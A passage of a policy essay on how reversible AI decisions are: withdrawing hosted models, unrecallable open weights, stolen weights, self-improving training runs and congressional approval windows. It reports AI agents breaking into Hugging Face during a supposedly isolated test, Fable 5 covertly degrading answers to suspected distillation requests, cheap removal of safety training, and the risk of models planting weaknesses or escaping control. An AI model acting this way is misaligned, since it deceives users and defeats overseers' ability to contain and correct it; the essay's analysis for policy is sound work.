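Lifting the order did not restore the weeks of lost access. Organisations that had used Mythos 5 to defend their systems went at least two weeks without it, and some foreign partners were still waiting at the end of June. Anthropic reports that a filter it added blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points to a longer-lasting effect. Governments that watched Washington cut off their citizens overnight still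 have a strong reason to build their own models or find other suppliers. In a close race with a rival, a nineteen-day interruption could also do much more harm to a national project than it did to Anthropic.

### What a withdrawal leaves behind

After the suspension, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products to find every internal tool that called either model, including tools that switched to the newest model automatically. They then had to disable or reroute those tools and record when access stopped. Before moving work to another model, they also had to check whether their contracts, data rules or industry regulations required a new review.

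This was manageable because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days, and the older Opus 4.8 was still available. A hospital that had relied on a government model for a year might have retrained its staff and dropped its old procedures, so switching the model off could endanger patients. Officials would then hesitate even with good reason. A hosted model's reversal window therefore tends to close slowly, as people come to depend on the model. Most uses could probably still be reversed after sixty days, particularly if the operator keeps an older model ready to take over.

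Withdrawing a model also leaves users with the answers it has already given. Someone who used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw. A rival developer can collect a hosted model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. AI Central reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 at first gave weaker answers, without telling the user, to requests that looked like attempts to distil it or to build competing frontier models. After developers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Distillation transfers only some of a model's ability, but a developer who has already collected the answers can keep training on them after the operator cuts off access.

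Real-world harm is the hardest effect to undo. In three days, a criminal could use a model to break into a company and copy its customer records. Suspending the model would prevent the next theft but would not recover those records. The operator of a hosted model at least has evidence of what happened. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If Congress voted at the end of a sixty-day period, an operator with the same rule would already have deleted the first month's records. A statute that relies on a later vote should require operators to keep records longer.

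### Why nobody can recall published weights

Because people run downloaded models on their own machines, the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account or switching off a server. The developer also doesn't know who has copies, since anyone who downloads the files can pass them on. A court can order the holders it knows about to delete them, but it cannot inspect every disk, and people in other countries may ignore the order.

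A recall of released weights would probably fail even if almost every holder complied, because one surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. Suppose that each holder independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting the model. With ten copies, the chance that all of them are deleted is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent. With a hundred copies it is 37 per cent, and with a thousand it is about one in 23,000. The real odds would be worse, because the people most determined to keep a dangerous model are the least likely to comply.

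Developers have occasionally tried to take back a released model. In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published the language model WizardLM-2 and removed it within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded it and put copies back online. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, but other users kept a mirror on the same site. Microsoft's researchers acted about as fast as anyone could expect, so a shorter deadline for Congress would not have helped in a case like theirs.

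Bengio and more than 30 other specialists reached the same general conclusion in a survey of the evidence for governments. They write that once a model's weights are public, there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of the copies (Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). They add that hosting sites can remove a model, which keeps it from many casual users, but motivated people can still get it from someone who kept a copy. A developer also cannot make users install a repaired version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release.

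Hosting sites do not always use their limited power to remove models. In November 2026 Hugging Face removed a model that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks. But *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed were on the site in July, and that many remained. Other sites exist to defeat removals. Pirate Face, in *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, offers open models as torrents, which let users' computers exchange pieces of a file directly, so no central server holds the only copy. The anonymous site's claim that nobody can take these models down is advertising, but torrents have long kept pirated films in circulation.

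A model's size offers some protection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the main danger at first comes from well-resourced groups. Tse works at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and his co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, so the framework was not written by people hostile to openness. But they note that one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Computing power also gets cheaper, so more people could run the surviving copies each year.

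Irreversibility can also protect good users. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the attack to two of its own models. Hugging Face asked leading American models to help analyse the breach, but their safeguards blocked the request. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. No company or government could have withdrawn that model from Hugging Face during the emergency, whereas Lutnick's letter had withdrawn Mythos 5 from its users a month earlier.

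Releasing a model's weights can be irreversible without being disastrous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open models, acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but warns that this is not evidence of safety. For weak models, the benefits to researchers, small companies and speakers of neglected languages may well exceed the harm.

### Whether the safeguards survive

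So far, safeguards usually haven't lasted after a model's release, which gives officials more reason to worry about copies. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers did so. One team undid the safety training of a large Meta model with less than $200 of computing. Another found that further training on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, so a user can damage the safeguards without meaning to.

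Researchers have also removed safeguards from a hosted model through a service that lets customers customize it. In that case, the operator can close the service and restore the original model. With public weights, the same modification costs less and is permanent.

Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model have mostly worked poorly. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that a little further training on unrelated material can bring it back. They also warn that tests of these methods can make the protection look stronger than it is.

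The most promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist deliberate retraining for harm ten times more effectively than defences added later. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies that found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, whereas Bengio and colleagues caution that filtering may also reduce useful abilities. Both can be true, since a model trained without advanced virology would be less useful to vaccine researchers but could still write good software.

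Filtering has limits that matter for a national AGI project. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell which training material produces which ability. A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied later, for example through a connected library of scientific papers, and a model that reasons better could presumably do more with it. Finally, filtering protects a released model only if engineers did it before training, perhaps a year before anyone proposed to publish the weights, so officials who first consider release during an emergency will be too late to add this protection.

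OpenAI offers the best evidence on the other side. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained them to do harm and reported that they still fell short of its threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test because it measures what a hostile user could make of the model. But the result shows that those models were not capable enough to be very dangerous, not that their safeguards held. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with size, so the result may not hold for a much larger model.

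### When open models are close behind

Supporters of release reply that if other developers will soon publish an equally good model, the project's own release only brings the danger forward. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. If the gap is eight months, publishing the project's weights gives attackers a model of that quality eight months early. On this view, the release is irreversible, but most of its effect is temporary.

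This reasoning resembles the usual test for open releases, which is based on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. Anthropic used the same idea when it argued that weaker models could reproduce the result in the Amazon report. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. The argument is sound for a model no better than those already online, because releasing it adds little risk.

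This argument is much weaker for the models a national AGI project would want to build, since the project's purpose is to be ahead. Eight months can be valuable to defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations so they could find flaws in their systems before attackers had an equally good tool. Publishing the weights would have given attackers and defenders the tool on the same day.

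The gap also depends on what the leading developers do. Other developers can build on published weights, so each release by a leader helps the followers catch up. Once models become dangerous enough, a follower might not publish an equally capable one. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending any release that crosses certain danger lines, and Straight Arrow reported that the United States and China were both considering new restrictions. If the leading developers all stopped publishing once models became that dangerous, the eight months could become many years, unless the project had already published its own weights.

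Both surveys warn that small increases in risk also accumulate. Suppose each of ten releases raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by half a percentage point. Each developer can truthfully say its own release changed little, but together the releases add about five points. An official who compares each new model only with the last one published will miss the total increase.

The small gap is also a reason to wait for approval. If an equally good open model is due in eight months anyway, a sixty-day wait reduces the public's early access from eight months to six.

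Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in steps. Vetted security partners tested it first, and then the company opened wider access through its own servers. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until that last step, Z.AI could still have stopped the release. A government could follow the same order, giving defenders early access through its own servers and publishing the weights last.

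### Stolen weights

Decisions about a hosted model can be reversed only while nobody else has its weights. On the weekend of the Fable 5 suspension, rumours spread that somebody had posted the model on the Pirate Bay, a site for sharing pirated files. PJ Media's *Why Did the Smartest AI in the World Just Go Dark?* (2026), an opinion piece, traced the rumours to a prank on X, and other users pointed out that the site listed no such file. If the rumours had been true, Lutnick's order would have cut off Anthropic's paying customers, but anyone who had downloaded the model and owned computers powerful enough to run it could have kept using it.

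Theft has much the same result as publication, except that the thief may not share the model. That may be less harmful than publication if the thief is a criminal who wants to sell it quietly, but more harmful if the thief works for a hostile government, which would then have the only other copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that stolen models would probably be more capable than published ones, and might lack any of the precautions that developers take before an open release. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

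In February 2023 Meta began to share its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online as a torrent. Meta asked sites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating. One person with legitimate access was enough to leak the weights without a break-in. Sharing a model with an ally would create the same risk and give far more people access.

A notify-then-ratify rule does not fit theft, because the owner may discover the loss only months later, when reporting it to Congress within 48 hours would protect nothing. But officials affect the risk of theft when they choose how many copies of the weights exist, who can reach them, and whether the building is secure before a run produces anything worth stealing. Bengio and colleagues expect that some security improvements could come quickly, but that protecting hardware supply chains and facilities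 would take years. Congress would need to demand those measures when it funds the project.

### Published methods

A developer can also publish how it built a model. Once competitors have read about a new training technique, withdrawing the paper cannot make the technique secret again. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and nearly every leading language model now uses some version of it, including those of Google's strongest competitors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published how it had trained its R1 model to reason. Within weeks, university researchers had reproduced the effect cheaply in small models.

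Physicists faced the same problem before the Second World War. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to keep their findings on uranium secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined and reported in *Nature* on 22 April that a splitting uranium atom releases several neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Two days later two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive. In 1940 American physicists withheld their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists tested less pure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce.

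Someone who obtains a model's weights can use the model at once, while someone who reads about a method still needs engineers, data and a great deal of computing power. This delay leaves the government some control even after a method leaks, for example by limiting exports of advanced chips. But methods also leak much more easily. Weights may fill several terabytes, and security staff can watch for a transfer of that size, but an engineer who changes employers can remember the central idea.

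## Self-improving training runs: how long they stay stoppable

Engineers can stop a training run at any moment by ending the computing jobs, and they can keep the latest checkpoint to resume later. This suggests that Congress could safely judge the decision to start a self-improving run afterwards, but only while the run's effects stay inside the project. A project cannot recall published weights or take back a method that a competitor has learned. A fast run creates more chances for its effects to get out within sixty days.

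### What the AI does in such a run

In ordinary training, people choose the data, model design and training method that determine how good the next model will be. They write the code and start a run in which software adjusts the model's weights for weeks or months. The new model is not used to design its successor.

In a self-improving run, AI systems do much of the research. A finished model proposes changes to the training method, writes the code, tests the changes in small experiments and helps train a stronger model. The stronger model then takes over this work, so a self-improving "run" is a series of ordinary training runs.

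Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Its staff still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. But its model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

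Anthropic also had its agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

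Because AI has taken on more of the development work gradually, a self-improving run may have no clear start date. Anyone drafting an approval rule would have to decide how much of the work AI must do before the rule applies, and a project could stay just under that threshold for a long time.

### Stopping and going back

The leading laboratories stopped some of their training several times in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks.

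OpenAI also briefly paused training for its most capable systems. It had only recently resumed by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company held back one version of its Astra model in late September and released a new one nearly two months later. A leading company thus halted some of its most important work during a race and still released a new product that autumn.

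Anthropic went further on 30 November. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), it had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

These pauses are good evidence that engineers can halt a run and that a company can tolerate a pause of a few weeks. They are weaker evidence about a national project, because the companies chose to stop, whereas a president who had started a run to beat a rival might resist. People were still directing the research in the runs that OpenAI and Anthropic paused. The run Anthropic delayed for six weeks had also not begun, and such runs are the easiest to put off.

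Returning to a checkpoint discards the training done since it was saved. If engineers save the model every six hours, going back to the last save loses at most six hours of training. If they discover a flaw that entered two generations earlier, they may lose months. They may also have to discard software, because a checkpoint restores a model's weights, but in a self-improving run the AI would also have written much of the code that trains, tests and monitors its successors. An error in that code, or a weakness that a model deliberately put there, would survive the rollback unless someone found it.

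### What a halt cannot undo

A run that engineers can stop may still become irreversible if the AI acts on systems outside the project, its methods leak, a rival reacts, or the people in charge lose the ability to judge what they are stopping.

AI agents have already acted outside their project. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that should have been isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the break-in on 26 August. Those agents were taking a test, not building a successor, but a self-improving run would need similar agents to work for longer and with more access. Halting them would prevent further break-ins but would not undo any that had already happened.

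The security around a training run may also be weaker than its managers think. UNN reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems during its six-week delay. Most of them may have been minor, but a capable model could need only one serious flaw to escape. Outside those systems, it would find many more. Anthropic says that one of its models found over ten thousand severe vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that people now struggle to fix such flaws as fast as AI finds them.

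Leaked methods would remain usable after the run that produced them was stopped. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained in November why the company had withheld evidence about what was speeding up its research. Publishing it, he wrote, "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also cited its commercial sensitivity. If he is right about the risk, a project could delete every checkpoint and still have created something dangerous, because its staff would remember the discoveries. Deleting checkpoints would not recover stolen weights either.

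A rival may react as soon as it learns or suspects that a run has begun. If China started its own run in response, an American halt would not stop China's. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh warns that China might escalate, even at the risk of a world war, if it saw the United States trying to gain a decisive advantage. Both governments would also find it hard to prove that they had stopped. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. It thinks that if one laboratory paused alone, this would mainly change who is ahead. Much the same applies to a country.

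The people in charge can lose the ability to judge a training run while they are still able to stop it. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company cautions that counting lines of code overstates the real gain. Human review became a bottleneck, and the company now uses Claude to check proposed changes, most of which Claude has written. Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

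In a long training run, mistakes of this kind could build up from one generation to the next. Anthropic describes one of several possible futures in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models compounds with each generation, becoming more common and harder to explain until people can no longer control the systems. It thinks capable models might instead solve the problem. If overseers notice something wrong in the sixth generation but cannot tell whether it began in the fifth or the second, they do not know which checkpoint is safe. They could return to a model from before the run and lose everything the run had gained, but officials who fear a rival would be very reluctant to do so. Congress would know no more than the overseers, since it would depend on the project's reports.

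None of these events happens on a schedule, so a self-improving run has no fixed date after which nobody can undo it. But the longer the run continues, the more likely it is that at least one of them has happened. Nobody has measured the daily chance. If it stayed at one in a thousand, the chance over 62 days (the 48 hours for a report plus the sixty-day limit) would be about 6 per cent. At one in two hundred a day it would be about 27 per cent, and at one in a hundred about 46 per cent. The daily chance would probably rise as the models improved.

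### How much AI speeds up its own development

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

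Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 those scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

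Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger effect, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For instance, an experiment still has to wait for computers, however quickly someone wrote the code.

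METR's figure could be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster by comparison. The figure could also be too low for the coming months if Anthropic automates more of its research.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, draws attention to those deletions, to METR's close ties with the industry and to Anthropic's approaching share sale, for which the company wanted a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The financial motive is also mixed, because investors like to hear that a company is improving quickly but have less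 reason to welcome a suggestion that it may lose control of its products.

Anthropic's own assessments deserve at least as much caution. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample. METR later judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, but it had used its own models to do the rating.

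### Whether the loop can feed itself

Research that goes twice as fast with AI's help may still depend on people for each further gain. Self-improvement would sustain itself only if each improvement in AI led to another at least as large.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in a result when its cause changes by one per cent. In the simplest loop, better AI raises research output, and more research output improves AI. Multiplying the two elasticities gives the further percentage improvement in AI that follows from a one per cent improvement.

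Suppose that a 10 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 5 per cent (an elasticity of 0.5), and that 10 per cent more research output improves AI by 8 per cent (an elasticity of 0.8). The product of the two elasticities is 0.4, so an initial gain of 10 per cent leads to a further 4 per cent, then 1.6 per cent and so on, and the total levels off at about 17 per cent. With a product of 0.9, the total would level off at 100 per cent. With a product of 1 or more, it would never level off.

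These numbers are invented, but they show why a small change near the threshold matters. In a rough calculation in mid-September, Cunningham and colleagues found that the real feedback loops were too weak to sustain themselves but appeared to be getting stronger. They also allow that AI might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at valuable work in general. Anthropic's index could not rule that out, because its tasks are easily checked.

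Their estimate came seven weeks before METR's report, which led several forecasters to expect faster progress. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but Infobae notes that METR's researchers had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year.

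The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, now puts the most likely arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It changed mainly because of METR's finding, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), so it adds little independent support. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on its own scale, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which cites the company's safety documentation.

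Amodei said at the end of November that current models could not yet create their successors without human involvement, but might soon be able to. The evidence that they can't yet do this is stronger than the evidence that they soon could. The evidence overall justifies planning for a self-sustaining loop of models building their successors within the next few years, but it is too weak to predict when that loop would begin.

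### What 62 days would cover

A time limit set in days allows more progress when research goes faster. The table multiplies 62 days by an assumed speed-up to show how long the same progress would have taken at the old pace.

| Assumed speed-up | Equivalent time at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range | 81 days, or under 3 months |
| 2 times, METR's central estimate | 124 days, or about 4 months |
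| 3 times, the top of METR's range | 186 days, or about 6 months |
| 5 times | 310 days, or about 10 months |
| 10 times | 620 days, or about 20 months |

METR's range describes one company in October 2026. The fivefold and tenfold speedups are assumptions about a future project, and no outside measurement supports them yet. The table also assumes a constant speed. If research began at twice the old pace and doubled again halfway through, the 62 days would cover about six months of progress instead of four.

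Models already change quickly enough to complicate a later vote. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in the second half of 2026: one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. If a 62-day clock had started on 1 August, it would have ended on 2 October. By then at least one more model was ready, and possibly two, so members of Congress would have prepared to vote on a model that already had a successor.

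A run that has made twenty months of progress can still be reversed if nothing has escaped. Congress can refuse approval on day 62 and the engineers can go back to the starting checkpoint, just as they could after four months' worth of progress. Refusing would be harder politically, though, because members would have to vote to give up a far stronger model, perhaps one that had begun to help with medicine or defence, while a rival carried on.

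The same arithmetic supports acting first. If research went ten times faster, a rival that began 62 days earlier would gain a lead equal to about 20 months of progress at the old pace. Waiting for Congress before starting would then be a serious disadvantage, if the rival had already begun and its lead would last. If research went only twice as fast, the lead would be about four months, which a country with more computing power might close.

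### Approval at the start, at each stage or at a measured level

The case for requiring approval at the start is that no model has escaped yet and the people in charge still understand the one they have. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill that would halt AI that develops new AI. Casar repeated in November that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

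But Congress would know least at that point, because it would have no results from the run. It would also have to decide what counted as starting one. The amount of computing, which triggers the bill's pause on advanced systems, measures the size of a run but not how much of the research AI is doing. METR found that faster growth in computing had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so a limit based on computing alone could miss the change that makes a run self-improving.

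Approval could instead depend on a measured capability. Anthropic's safety policy already has such a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company would cross it if overall progress were twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI were the plausible cause. Such a rule would apply only to models capable enough to be dangerous.

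It is hard to agree on whether someone has crossed the line. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, but Cotra read METR's report and concluded that it already had. METR's interval for the benchmark scores, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values above and below two, so a court could not easily have said who was right. A sustained rate also takes months to establish, and by then the faster research would already have happened. Secrecy makes this harder, because a measurement based only on released models would have missed part of the acceleration. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was about 1.7, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

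A capability threshold protects a legislature's right to refuse only if the law requires the project to stop when it reaches the threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "High" rating for self-improvement and still released the model. That may have been reasonable, since the rating calls for stronger safeguards and does not forbid release.

Stage-by-stage approval, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints, avoids some of these problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams, one version would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. He also proposes risk assessments before training and government authority to block unsafe models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted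 a 14-day wait.

A wait would slow self-improvement where its gains compound, because the newest model could not immediately work on the next one. If a project needs 45 days to build each generation, it can build about eight a year. With a 14-day wait it could build about six, and with a 75-day wait about three. The real slowdown would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. Companies would also be tempted to shorten the wait, as the gap between Amodei's recommendation and his own company's 14 days suggests.

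For a national project, Congress could use such a wait to decide whether a new model may work on its successor. The project would report each new model within 48 hours, outside experts would test it, and Congress would then vote. A wait of at least 62 days would give legislators as much time as they have under the War Powers Resolution, but the model would do no research until they agreed. They would also be judging a finished system with test results, which would tell them more than a plan for a training run.

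Safety experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that Amodei's proposal as a whole would not stop the most dangerous advances. A wait of 60 or 90 days would not stop a model from escaping during training, before the wait begins. It would also leave a run unchecked if overseers could no longer understand the test results. Congress would therefore still need to require secure buildings, outside monitoring and a way for staff to halt a run immediately.

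The definition of a new model would matter as much as the length of the waiting period. If engineers improved one model a little every day, they could claim that they had never built a new one and that the waiting period had never begun. Congress could prevent this by requiring new approval after a fixed period or a fixed gain in capability, whichever came first.

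## Whether Congress can decide in time

A waiting period protects Congress's right to refuse only if both houses can make an informed decision before it ends. Critics of prior approval doubt that Congress can, because it has talked about AI for years and passed almost no laws on it. Yet Congress has voted on wars and on a financial crisis within days of a president's request, and in one case on the same afternoon.

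### Four fast votes

The table counts from the president's request, or his administration's first draft, to his signature.

| Measure | Request | Signature | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war on Japan | 8 December 1941, 12:30 pm | 8 December, 4:10 pm | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Gulf of Tonkin Resolution | 5 August 1964 | 10 August | 5 days |
| Authorisation of force after 11 September | 12 September 2001 | 18 September | 6 days |
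| Bank rescue | 20 September 2008 | 3 October | 13 days |

Only one member of Congress voted against war with Japan in 1941. Members needed little information because Japan had bombed Pearl Harbor the day before and the whole country knew it. In 2001, Congress took two days to narrow the White House's draft authorization of military force and vote on it, but did not add an end date.

In September 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page draft asking for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, with a clause that shielded his decisions from the courts. Over the next week negotiators allowed some court review, added outside oversight and split the money into instalments, the last of which Congress could block within fifteen days. The House still rejected the bill on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell about 7 per cent that day. The Senate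 added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance, and the House passed that version four days after rejecting the first.

Members therefore had a real chance to refuse in an emergency, and their refusal delayed the rescue by only four days. They had less control over how the money was spent. Eleven days after the signing, Paulson announced that he would spend $250 billion on bank shares instead of mortgage assets, which the law's broad wording allowed. Releasing the money in instalments gave Congress another chance to refuse after the first had gone out, and this is worth copying for a long training run.

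### A quick vote on a false report

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night, and the next day he asked Congress to support "all necessary measures" against further aggression. On 7 August the House agreed by 416 votes to 0 and the Senate by 88 to 2.

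The second attack almost certainly never happened. Within hours, the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. Congress voted without seeing his cable. In a study released by the National Security Agency in 2005, agency historian Robert Hanyok concluded that its analysts had misread intercepted messages and passed on mainly those that supported the claim of an attack.

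Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also assured senators that the navy had played no part in South Vietnamese raids on the nearby coast and had not known about them. In fact, the United States was helping to run the raids. A Pentagon source had told Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon, one of the two who voted No, to ask for the ship's log, but the Senate voted without it.

Johnson and his successor relied on the resolution to fight a large war, and Congress did not repeal it until January 1971. Fulbright, the senator behind the 1972 nuclear amendment, had steered the resolution through the Senate and came to regret it bitterly.

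The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution was formally prior approval of the war that followed, but it was a weak check because the people asking for the vote also supplied all the facts. A longer debate probably would not have helped much, since the Foreign Relations Committee did not examine the cables closely until 1968. Members needed someone independent who could read Herrick's message the day he sent it. Congress would be in the same position if a president reported that a rival had begun a self-improving AI run, or if a project's own staff presented the only test results.

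### Requests that waited

These four votes overstate how quickly Congress tends to act, because in each case a president was asking for more power and the leaders of both houses wanted a vote. When leaders disagree, a request can wait for months even if most members support it. President Joe Biden asked for further military aid to Ukraine on 20 October 2023 and signed the law on 24 April 2024, 187 days later. The House passed the aid by 311 to 112 once the Speaker allowed a vote.

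Sometimes Congress is not available to vote. The House could pass nothing for three weeks in October 2023 because it had removed its Speaker and could not agree on another. In 2025, during a dispute over government funding, it held no votes between 19 September and 12 November, a gap of 54 days that would have used up almost all of a sixty-day clock.

A founding statute could reduce this risk by fixing the text of the approval in advance, barring amendments and filibusters (long debates that let 41 senators block most bills), and recalling both houses when a request arrives. Congress has voted on trade agreements under similar rules since the 1970s. Either house can still set such rules aside, and a determined Speaker usually manages to do so.

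### The record on AI

Federal law still has no general rules for building frontier models. As of June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. In September, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers were promoting new proposals, but that there was little sign Congress would pass a first law on AI models.

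Congress's earlier attempts to legislate on AI mostly ended in reports. In 2024, Senator Chuck Schumer's working group recommended at least $32 billion of spending. All 24 members of a House task force endorsed 14 bills. Some got through committee, but none reached a vote of the full House. Representative Don Beyer, a task force member, blamed "strange but real reasons", according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). The Senate did vote 99 to 1 in July 2025, but only to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

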